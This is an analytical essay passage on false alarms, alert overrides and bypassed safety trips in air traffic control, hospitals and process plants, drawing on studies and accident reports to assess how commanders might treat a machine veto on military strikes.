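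Some real alerting systems are that bad or worse. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they may have counted some true alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months to be false. These figures alone do not show that the controllers began to ignore alerts.

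### What the person can check

The controllers had their own radar display and were already watching the aircraft. Bliss's students and the building's occupant in the evacuation model had much less information. In four experiments with 256 participants, Manzey and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. The main task was quality control with the help of an alarm, and 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were right. The researchers varied this percentage by changing the base rate.

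In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, most students ignored a significant number of them. In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and this cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. Making the check more laborious in the third experiment did not bring the effect back. Adding a further task in the fourth experiment changed the result, as one would expect if busy people check less.

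The effort of checking mattered surprisingly little, though a laboratory may understate its effect. Participants who checked lost some time on another task, but they did not have colleagues under fire. The finding still suggests that a headquarters should worry more about how many other jobs the officer has than about whether a check takes two steps or four.

Being able to check the data doesn't always prevent the harm from false alarms. Dixon's students could check their gauge too, but reading it took mental effort and the target kept drifting. They still caught most of the true alarms, but much later than students with a perfect alarm. This suggests that after false alarms, people who can't check tend to ignore alarms, while those who can check may respond slowly. Controllers largely avoided both problems, probably because they had already seen the conflict coming.

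Objections to strikes would likewise vary in how easily an officer could check them. He can check a match with the no-strike list against a second map in seconds, if he has one and isn't needed on another call. If the objection is that the men in a video may be a family, and he has only that same video to check, his position is much closer to that of the students in the first experiment.

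## Overridden alerts and ignored alarms in hospitals

Hospitals use two kinds of warning that are relevant to machine vetoes. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Prescribing software warns a doctor about an order, for instance because the patient is allergic to the drug. The software is the closer parallel to a machine veto because it checks a decision someone has just made, and that person can usually override it. There is better evidence on how fast people respond to the monitors, because a camera can record when a nurse enters the room.

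### Alarms from bedside monitors

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most only appeared on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each bed, about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false.

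An alarm can also be accurate and still need no response. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's state, and called a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 76 per cent of alarms were valid but only 13 per cent were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39 per cent were valid and 1 per cent were actionable.

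Other papers sometimes blur the distinction between false alarms and accurate alarms that need no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the share of false alarms at 86 to 99.5 per cent. The Philadelphia figures for alarms that needed no action, 87 and 99 per cent, fall within that range, but only 24 per cent of the intensive-care alarms were wrong about the patient. Objections to strikes will be ambiguous in the same way, because a machine can correctly identify a school near the target and veto a strike that is lawful.

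Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23 per cent of intensive-care alarms were actionable. The original veto was right in 8 per cent of its objections, a rate that would fall between those of the Philadelphia ward and intensive care unit.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a room, to see whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially serious alarm sounded with no staff present. They compared this time with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

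| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: time to answer half / three quarters of alarms | Ward: time to answer half / three quarters of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 / 8.0 minutes | 9.8 / 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 / 17.8 minutes | 11.6 / 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 / 28.4 minutes | 8.3 / 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response time grew much longer as needless alarms accumulated. On the ward it barely changed, but the cutoff for the slowest quarter of responses rose from 18 minutes to nearly an hour. An auditor who looked only at the ward's typical response time would have missed this slowdown. The figures in the bottom row are rough because they come from only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

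Alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action, would produce this pattern. But a patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also keep the nurse busy, and the nurse may already know why the monitor keeps sounding. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patient was.

Their larger follow-up study, which filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours, weakened the case for a short-term effect. It found no link between response time and the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours. The average response took more than ten minutes, and fewer than 1 per cent of alarms were actionable, according to a US government agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Healio's *Nurse response time to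 alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists the factors that did matter, including how long the nurse had been at work, how many patients she had and how serious the condition was. Years of needless alarms could still have slowed every nurse in the study, but comparing two-hour periods wouldn't show it.

Some apparent alarm fatigue may be triage. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch newborn unit for about 2,400 hours. When the nurse was outside the room, she came within 90 seconds for only 26 per cent of critical alarms. Yet most nurses considered these alarms clinically relevant, and as a group they did not feel they received too many to handle. They checked a handheld device first and used what they knew of the infant to decide whether to go.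 The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so it had often stopped before anyone could reach the room.

The nurses may have been choosing well which alarms to answer, but this study can't confirm it because Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse responded to it. An important alarm that everyone ignored would have counted as irrelevant.

In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested whether removing needless alarms helps staff respond, using a simulator with 30 nurses and nursing assistants. Half of them heard 18 alarms, 10 of which needed no action. The other half heard the same sequence without 7 of the needless alarms. The second group dealt with 87 per cent of its alarms, compared with 69 per cent in the first group, and made fewer errors. But these percentages include needless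 alarms, so part of the difference could come from the second group having fewer alarms that people were right to skip. Klopfenstein and colleagues write that it is still unknown whether cutting needless alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

### When an override is the right decision

Doctors override most of the alerts they see while prescribing. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69 per cent of 199 alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review by Poly, Islam and colleagues, found override rates of 46 to 96 per cent across studies.

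Somebody has to check the patients' notes to find out how often doctors were wrong to override an alert, because override rates don't show this. Nanji and colleagues (2018) did so for a large American teaching hospital in *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*. Doctors there overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60 per cent of all the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

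That average hides large differences between kinds of alert. The reviewers agreed with 98 per cent of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5 per cent of overrides of allergy alerts. But when the software suggested a different drug or dose because of the patient's weak kidneys, they agreed with only 2.2 per cent of overrides. A hospital that tracked only its overall override rate would miss this difference. Poly and colleagues also found a wide spread between studies, with reviewers approving anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent of overrides.

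Doctors can be right to override nearly all the alerts they see. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts against patients' records and classed only 28 (7.3 per cent) as clinically relevant. A doctor who judged each of those alerts correctly would override about 93 per cent. The 7.3 per cent is probably too low for the system as a whole, because the reviewers picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. It is still close to the original veto's precision.

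If people override a larger share of alerts than the share that are wrong, they must have overridden some correct ones. About 8 per cent of the original veto's objections are right, so if a commander overrode 98 per cent and accepted only 2 per cent, at least three quarters of the bad orders that the veto caught would have gone ahead. A commander who overrode 92 per cent could have accepted every correct objection, but he may still have overridden some and accepted incorrect ones instead.

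Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. Many of those overrides may well have been mistakes. If even 5 per cent of the alerts were correct, the prescribers overrode about 4,000 correct ones.

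Masud and colleagues found good reasons for many of the overrides, though they did not have reviewers judge each one. Only 9.7 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 per cent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. A patient who has taken a drug without trouble since then is probably not allergic to it. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of the alerts, but they call for research on how to do so safely.

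The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert are poor evidence of whether they thought about it. The most common recorded reason, at 43 per cent, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the menu's default option. An officer who has to choose a reason for each override could do the same, and his log would still make him look careful.

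### Whether overriding becomes a habit

Override normalization occurs when overriding alerts becomes the expected routine and stops being a decision. A high override rate in a single year can't show that this change has happened, so studies that follow the same software over time are more useful.

The longest record comes from two academic hospitals in Boston, where doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013 (Topaz and colleagues, 2016, *Rising Drug Allergy Alert Overrides in Electronic Health Records*). The share of alerts they accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7 to 12.4 per cent. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* that the override rate for opioid painkillers, which triggered most of these alerts, reached 89.7 per cent by 2013.

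The rise fits normalization, but the alerts may also have become worse. Allergy lists grow as patients return, and many entries record a side effect rather than an allergy. In the opioid study, 38 per cent of the recorded reactions were types that don't involve the immune system, such as an upset stomach. Doctors in Boston also overrode 90 per cent of repeated alerts, compared with 77 per cent of first-time ones. If repeats made up a growing share of alerts, the override rate would rise even if doctors treated any given alert the same way as before.

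Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in New York. The records covered drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. If clinicians grow numb with exposure, they should accept a new reminder often at first and less often over time. If they are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, get more alerts in one visit, or get many repeats for the same patient.

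The results supported part of the overload explanation. Each additional reminder in a visit cut the likelihood of acceptance by 30 per cent, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders cut it by 10 per cent. The amount of work had no detectable effect. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, as it should have if clinicians were becoming desensitized.

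Reading only the reviews could give a different impression. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, credit Ancker and colleagues with linking high alert volume to a "progressive shift from analytical to heuristic clinical decision-making". Ancker and colleagues analysed records of which alerts clinicians accepted, which don't show how the clinicians reasoned. Their test for a progressive change was negative.

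The negative result has limits. These clinicians had probably dealt with alerts for years and may already have been in the habit of ignoring them when each new reminder was introduced. Their response would then start low and stay there. Boston's data also cover ten years, a longer period in which a slow change could emerge.

The Alabama data are harder to explain without a habit of overriding. A patient's earlier use of a drug is the best reason to override an alert, but doctors overrode 98.9 per cent of alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8 per cent of alerts for drugs with no such record. The rate was 98.5 per cent for reactions that could be life-threatening. Some patients will have taken the drug at another hospital, but careful review of each alert seems unlikely to produce rates this similar. Doctors in Boston still seem to have distinguished between alerts, since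 they overrode about 74 per cent when the allergy was potentially life-threatening and the drug matched exactly, well below their overall rate.

The studies also disagree about workload. Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the amount of work, while the follow-up study in Philadelphia found that nurses responded more slowly late in a shift and when they had more patients. Both may be right, because a nurse has to walk to another room to answer an alarm, while a doctor can dismiss an alert with a click however busy she is.

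People can also ignore alerts without being tired of them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". A commander might reach the same view of a machine's vetoes in his first week, and rest or shorter shifts would not change it.

These studies better support the idea that clinicians override alerts because they are repeated and uninformative than the idea that clinicians gradually become numb to them. A military force could test which is happening with its own veto by comparing how commanders treat the first and fifth objections about the same site. It could also introduce a new type of objection and see whether commanders respond to it less over time.

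### Reminders, warnings and mandatory alerts

In the cases described so far, doctors could override nearly every alert with little effort. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai used three strengths of alert in the same prescribing software. Tang, Zhang and colleagues followed all 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024, nearly 5 per cent of the total, in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026).

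| Strength of alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The three groups covered different kinds of error, and rules, not chance, determined which alert a doctor saw, so the results don't show that a stronger alert stops more bad prescriptions. Doctors withdrew 68 per cent of prescriptions flagged for the wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7 per cent of those flagged because the drug didn't fit the diagnosis. A wrong dose is easy to correct, while a mismatch with the diagnosis may only mean that the doctor is prescribing the drug off-label or entered the diagnosis carelessly. If the hospital used reminders mostly for such mismatches, doctors would have ignored many of them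 however strong the alert was.

One nasal spray strongly affected the results. In April 2024 pharmacists revised the rule for its dose in children, and flagged prescriptions for it rose from between 2 and 4 a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors withdrew 85 per cent of the prescriptions flagged under this rule. Without the spray, the share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors withdrew falls from 33 to about 24 per cent. The record of a machine veto on strikes could depend as heavily on one rule that is easy to obey.

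The monthly share peaked at 40 per cent in May and was back to 33 per cent in December. That could be an early sign of normalization, or the mix of prescriptions may have changed.

The Shanghai system also used a second person, as some designs for a strike veto do. If a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning while a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist could approve or reject it. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. Only 1,384 prescriptions, about 1 per cent of those flagged, went to pharmacists, who ran out of time on 295. They approved 80 per cent of the rest, which suggests that most of the doctors' reasons were at least plausible. When pharmacists objected, doctors accepted the objection in 160 of 220 cases. In the other 60, doctors could insist by giving another reason, and 58 of those prescriptions were issued.

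Randomized trials can compare stronger and weaker alerts for the same kind of error. Two such trials at the University of Pennsylvania studied alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with certain other drugs. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert before going on, and the other saw the usual passive alert. Requiring a response had no detectable benefit. Clinicians who had to respond dropped the drug 25 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

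Hospitals sometimes use "hard stop" for an alert that doctors must respond to but can override, although in the terms used for strikes it is a soft veto. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied one that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of 1,243 alerts and postponed another 15 per cent. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" ("BPA" is the software's abbreviation for such an alert). In at least four cases, doctors seem to have prescribed a drug by mistake through the alert.

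The alert still influenced treatment. In the trial from which these data came, 50 per cent of patients whose doctors received it got an order in line with the recommendation, compared with 35 per cent of patients whose doctors didn't. Many of the doctors who received the alert must have dismissed it and then acted on it later, outside the window. Counting overrides alone would therefore have understated its effect. A commander planning a strike for next week could likewise override an objection and check the target afterwards, but one about to fire could not.

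The other Pennsylvania trial, also led by Strom and published in 2010, came much closer to a hard veto. It tested a "nearly hard stop" alert for orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to standard practice. Clinicians with the alert gave up the order 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group, according to Penn Medicine. The trial counted an order as given up if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes, so it would miss later reorders. More than two fifths of the clinicians who received the alert reordered the drug within those ten minutes.

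The university's review board halted the trial after about six months because four patients in the alert group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times reported in *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* that the delays lasted up to three days, though none of the four patients was harmed.

The trial was too small to measure how much bleeding the alert prevented, so it can't show whether the board stopped a useful alert. The alert group received 194 of the 342 alerts, and clinicians abandoned 111 of those orders. At the control group's rate, they would have abandoned about 26, or 85 fewer. That is one dangerous delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. If 1 in 20 of those drug combinations would have caused a serious bleed, the alert prevented about as many bleeds as it caused delays. The software could recognise the drug combination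 but apparently couldn't identify which patients needed both drugs despite the risk, and this limitation mattered more the stronger the alert was.

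## Alarm floods and bypassed safety trips in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants usually protect the same equipment in two ways. An alarm alerts an operator to a problem, such as too much liquid in a tank, and the operator decides how to respond. A trip automatically closes a valve or shuts the process down. An alarm resembles a soft veto, and a trip resembles a hard one. An interlock, which is similar to a trip, stops someone from taking a dangerous step, such as opening a valve on a vessel under pressure.

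In the simulated plant that *OperAItor* (2026) uses to test AI agents as operators, a worsening fault normally sets off an alarm first, then an interlock, and finally a shutdown of the whole plant. Acknowledging the alarm does not change the process or clear the interlock.

Operators can ignore or overlook an alarm, but to keep a trip from acting they have to bypass it, either by disabling it or by working around it. A bypass is riskier than overriding a single objection because it removes the protection from every later action until someone restores the trip.

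### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep it running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, one control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not drain out. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, and one of those pipes failed.

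In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system gave 87 per cent of its alarms high priority, so the ranking hardly helped the operators choose between them. They did not notice that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. A screen that compared the two flows might have made this obvious, but HSE found that the graphics gave no overview of the process. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

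Many of the 275 alarms were probably accurate, because one real fault can push dozens of measurements out of range. A single cause could also produce a burst of objections to strikes. If a video feed fails, or somebody mistakenly draws a protected zone around a whole district, the software may object to every order in the area within minutes. A false-alarm rate averaged over the campaign would not show these bursts.

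### Ten alarms in ten minutes

Two documents now set the usual limits on alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a body set up by plant owners. It first appeared in 1999 and drew heavily on research for HSE; the fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. ABB, which makes control systems, writes that the two have profoundly changed how engineers design alarms.

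EEMUA's limits apply to one operator and distinguish normal running from the minutes after a major upset:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
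| After a major upset | More than 100 | Operator very likely to abandon the alarm system |

ISA-18.2 also recommends that a plant spend less than about 1 per cent of the time in an alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. Industry guidance usually defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, counts the flood as over only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* recommends that about 5 per cent of alarms have high priority, compared with the 87 per cent at Milford Haven.

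Engineers questioned whether ten alarms in ten minutes was a sensible limit. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier study that filmed operators during simulated upsets and estimated that they needed about 49 seconds for each alarm. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute, which supports the limit. That limit would be too high for strikes if the officer had to call a ground team about each objection. If the original veto's 54 objections in a day of 1,000 orders arrived evenly, they would still be well within the limit for normal running.

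Plants meet the alarm limit for normal running much more easily than the limit for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected one to three months of data from each of 37 operators' consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged fewer than one alarm in ten minutes. None stayed below the upset limit throughout, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented, so the industry was probably doing worse. The data did not identify when upsets occurred, and the two consoles that came closest to meeting the upset limit each supplied only one month of data, so they may have had a quiet month.

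These figures are more than twenty years old. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, put the industry average at two to four alarms in ten minutes, still above the limit for normal running. More recent figures come from an Ohio refinery that met that limit in some months and then had a disastrous alarm flood.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022 a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms at one control position in the 12 hours before the fire. In January the same position had averaged fewer than five an hour.

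Naphtha, a flammable liquid, had overflowed from a tower into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. The screen showed it in the high-priority colour, but a control-room operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm warned of a higher level. He and his colleagues had received 55 alarms in those minutes. The brothers released naphtha from the drum onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46.

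Six repeating alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 alarms between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. The most frequent, which sounded 22 times in one minute, warned of high flow into the fuel gas drum. It was a clue to where the liquid was coming from, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve that fed the overflow stayed open until 7:04, after the fire had started.

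Engineers can reduce repeated alarms without changing the threshold at which an alarm first sounds. A deadband keeps the alarm from resetting until the measurement has moved well back into the safe range, so a level that hovers around the limit causes one alarm instead of dozens. A short delay filters out brief spikes. The CSB concluded that fuller use of these methods would have made the alarm flood manageable and could have let the operators stop the naphtha. Nobody can test that conclusion, but it fits the evidence from New York clinicians, who accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

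That evening an operator had used a cruder method: he "shelved" the tower's two high-level alarms, which temporarily hid them from the screen. The refinery limited shelving to 12 hours and prohibited it for some alarms. Such a limit keeps an alarm from staying hidden for months, but 12 hours was far too long here, since the fire started less than two hours after he shelved them.

The tower had no trip to make up for the missed alarms, so its protection depended on people noticing the right alarm. Before the fire, the refinery had identified a safeguard that would close the naphtha valve when the level rose too high, but had not installed it.

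The 1 per cent target in ISA-18.2 would not have revealed the danger in time. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood every month and still meet the target. Toledo met it in most months of 2022. The 12-hour flood was long enough to exceed it, but a monthly figure comes too late to help the operators on duty. CSB asked ISA to add targets for single floods, including their length and peak rate. CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the refinery has since adopted EEMUA's upset limits and tracks each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

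### Why a bypass becomes routine

A needless trip interrupts production, and restarting can be slow and dangerous. Suppose a faulty sensor keeps stopping a pump. A supervisor bypasses the trip until a technician can replace the sensor, which may be a reasonable decision. The part arrives late, the next shift takes over with the bypass still in place, and the pump runs well. After a few months, people may start to think the plant never needed the trip.

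Months without an accident are weak evidence that bypassing a trip is safe. If the danger that the trip guards against arises once in 20 years on average, a plant that bypasses it for a year still has a 95 per cent chance that nothing happens. Most supervisors who do this will conclude that it is safe, and the few who find out otherwise may do so only when there is an explosion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance". Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but engineers and managers examined it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. In Vaughan's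 account, they believed they were following the rules.

Override normalization is the same idea applied to warnings, but it can involve even less thought. NASA's engineers kept analysing the seals, while a doctor who dismisses an alert with the default reason may not examine anything.

In 2008 an explosion at Bayer's pesticide plant in West Virginia killed two workers. Operators had forgotten to fill a vessel with solvent before adding methomyl, a highly reactive chemical. An interlock should have stopped them from adding it, but they had bypassed the interlock. Bypassing it had become an accepted way to start the unit, and others had done so in earlier operations "with managers' knowledge", according to CSB's account in ISHN, a safety trade magazine.

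The explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, on 23 April 2004 fits the pattern less closely. It killed five people and injured three, according to CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). CSB concluded that an operator who meant to drain one reactor had probably gone to another, which was still running. An interlock kept the bottom valve shut while the reactor was under pressure. He connected an emergency air hose to force the valve open, and vinyl chloride poured out.

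The interlock was right to stop the operator, and he would have wanted to know that. Like the crew over Kunduz, he was about to act on something other than his intended target. But a valve that will not open does not show why, and he could easily have thought it was stuck.

The company had also received clear warnings, so a long run of harmless bypasses can't fully explain the accident. In 2003 an operator at its Louisiana plant opened the valve on the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. The company decided that Illiopolis needed no changes because its valve controls were different. In February 2004, two months before the explosion, an operator at Illiopolis bypassed the same kind of interlock and caused a large release. The company then judged that the interlock needed more controls but, CSB reports, did not act quickly enough.

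Accident reports show that bypassed trips and alarm problems persist in process plants. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) lists alarm management and the disabling of interlocks among the safety issues behind a 2018 fire in Texas. Such reports can't show how often a bypass leads to harm, because investigators rarely visit plants where a bypass had no consequences.

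### Permits, time limits and substitutes

Plants sometimes need to bypass a safety trip, for instance to test a sensor without stopping production. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, allows a plant to keep running with a trip bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. Somebody must authorise the bypass, usually by signing a permit, and the plant must record it and set a time limit.

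Suppose technicians take a tank's high-level trip out of service for four hours. Meanwhile, a worker might watch a separate gauge, with a radio and an order to stop the pump at a given level. After four hours, the technicians must restore the trip or ask for a new permit. Someone then has to decide whether the bypass should continue, so that it doesn't stay in place because everyone forgot about it.

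Such rules work only as well as they are enforced. At Illiopolis, a supervisor was supposed to approve any use of the air hose, but nothing physically prevented an operator from connecting it without approval. A force that required a superior's approval to override a veto would have the same weakness if the commander could bypass the software by sending the order over another channel.

When a trip is bypassed, a person often takes its place, and may be less reliable. Atkinson notes that safety studies often assume, without any real justification, that operators will fail to respond correctly to only one alarm in ten. If a trip fails one time in 100 and the worker who replaces it fails one time in ten, the bypass makes failure ten times as likely, even when everyone follows the rules.

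Atkinson's own experiment suggests that operators do not agree on which alarms call for a response. Trained operators provided 19 sets of ratings across two exercises, each simulating an upset, and everyone in the same exercise received the same alarms. They sorted each alarm into one of five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was below 0.2 in both exercises. All 13 operators in the larger exercise agreed that one alarm required action, but for another, two said it required action and five said it was of little use. The questionnaire may partly explain the low agreement, since it gave no guidance on how to use the categories.

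Engineers can also reduce needless trips, so that people have less reason to bypass them. A common method uses three sensors and trips the plant only if at least two detect danger. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal 1 per cent of the time and misses a real danger 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the group gives a false signal about 0.03 per cent of the time and misses about 0.7 per cent of dangers. Moving a sensor's threshold cannot lower both rates in this way. The gain shrinks if the same sludge can clog all three sensors, or if several reviewers of a strike rely on the same intelligence.

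### The altitude warning at Guam

A plane crash on Guam shows what can happen when people bypass a whole warning system because of its false alarms. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 was approaching the island's airport at night in rain. It descended too early and hit a hill about three miles short of the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

Controllers at Guam had a system to warn them when an aircraft flew dangerously low. Because it had produced many nuisance alerts, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had turned it off within 54 nautical miles of the radar, leaving it active only in a one-mile-wide ring beyond that, over the sea. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a working system would have alerted the controller about 64 seconds before the crash, enough time to warn the crew.

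The investigators mainly blamed the captain's poor handling of the approach and the two other crew members' failure to monitor and challenge him. They listed the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor. Even with a working system, the controller would have had to notice the alert and pass it on in time.

In detection theory terms, the FAA had set the threshold for a warning so high that both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate were zero almost everywhere aircraft might hit the ground. That makes sense only if the warnings are worth less than the trouble they cause. Even if most such warnings are nuisances, as Friedman-Berg and colleagues later estimated for aircraft en route, the rest could matter a great deal. The FAA could have looked for the approach paths that caused the nuisance alerts and adjusted the system there. A military force tired of objections based on old map data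 can likewise correct the data or switch off the check for a whole region.

The inhibition also had no expiry date. An FAA inspection noted the inhibition in 1995, two years before the crash, but the system stayed off. Under a permit like those used for plant trips, someone would at least have had to justify keeping it off.

### What plants do better than hospitals

IChemE defines a plant alarm as signalling a problem that needs operator action, and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have time to carry out their defined response before the situation gets worse. If engineers cannot say what the operator should do, they should remove the alarm or show the information elsewhere. Under this rule, staff on the Philadelphia hospital ward, where 1 per cent of monitor alarms were actionable, would have had to reconsider most of their alarm settings.

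For a strike veto, the rule would require each type of objection to come with a specific check, such as comparing the coordinates with a second map. "Possible civilian presence" would not satisfy the rule unless the officer had some way to look again.

Plants also keep better control than hospitals over what people switch off. A good bypass record shows who disabled which trip, for how long, and what protection replaced it. Hospital software often records a reason for each override, but the Alabama prescribers could pick a meaningless one and did not have to reconsider the override later.

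These advantages do not always prevent overload. Toledo had alarm priorities, limits on shelving and monthly statistics, but its operators were still overwhelmed. No study cited here compares how well plant operators and hospital staff respond to the same share of false alarms. Plants also have an easier task in one respect, because engineers know the equipment in advance and can agree on a response to each fault, while patients and targets vary much more.

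Stopping a plant process is usually safer than letting a dangerous fault continue, so tripping it on uncertain evidence can be justified. Hospitals and armies cannot count on stopping being the safer choice. The "nearly hard stop" for warfarin delayed treatment that four patients needed, and a blocked strike can leave troops under fire. A hard veto is therefore most like a plant trip when the strike can wait, as with a planned attack on a building.

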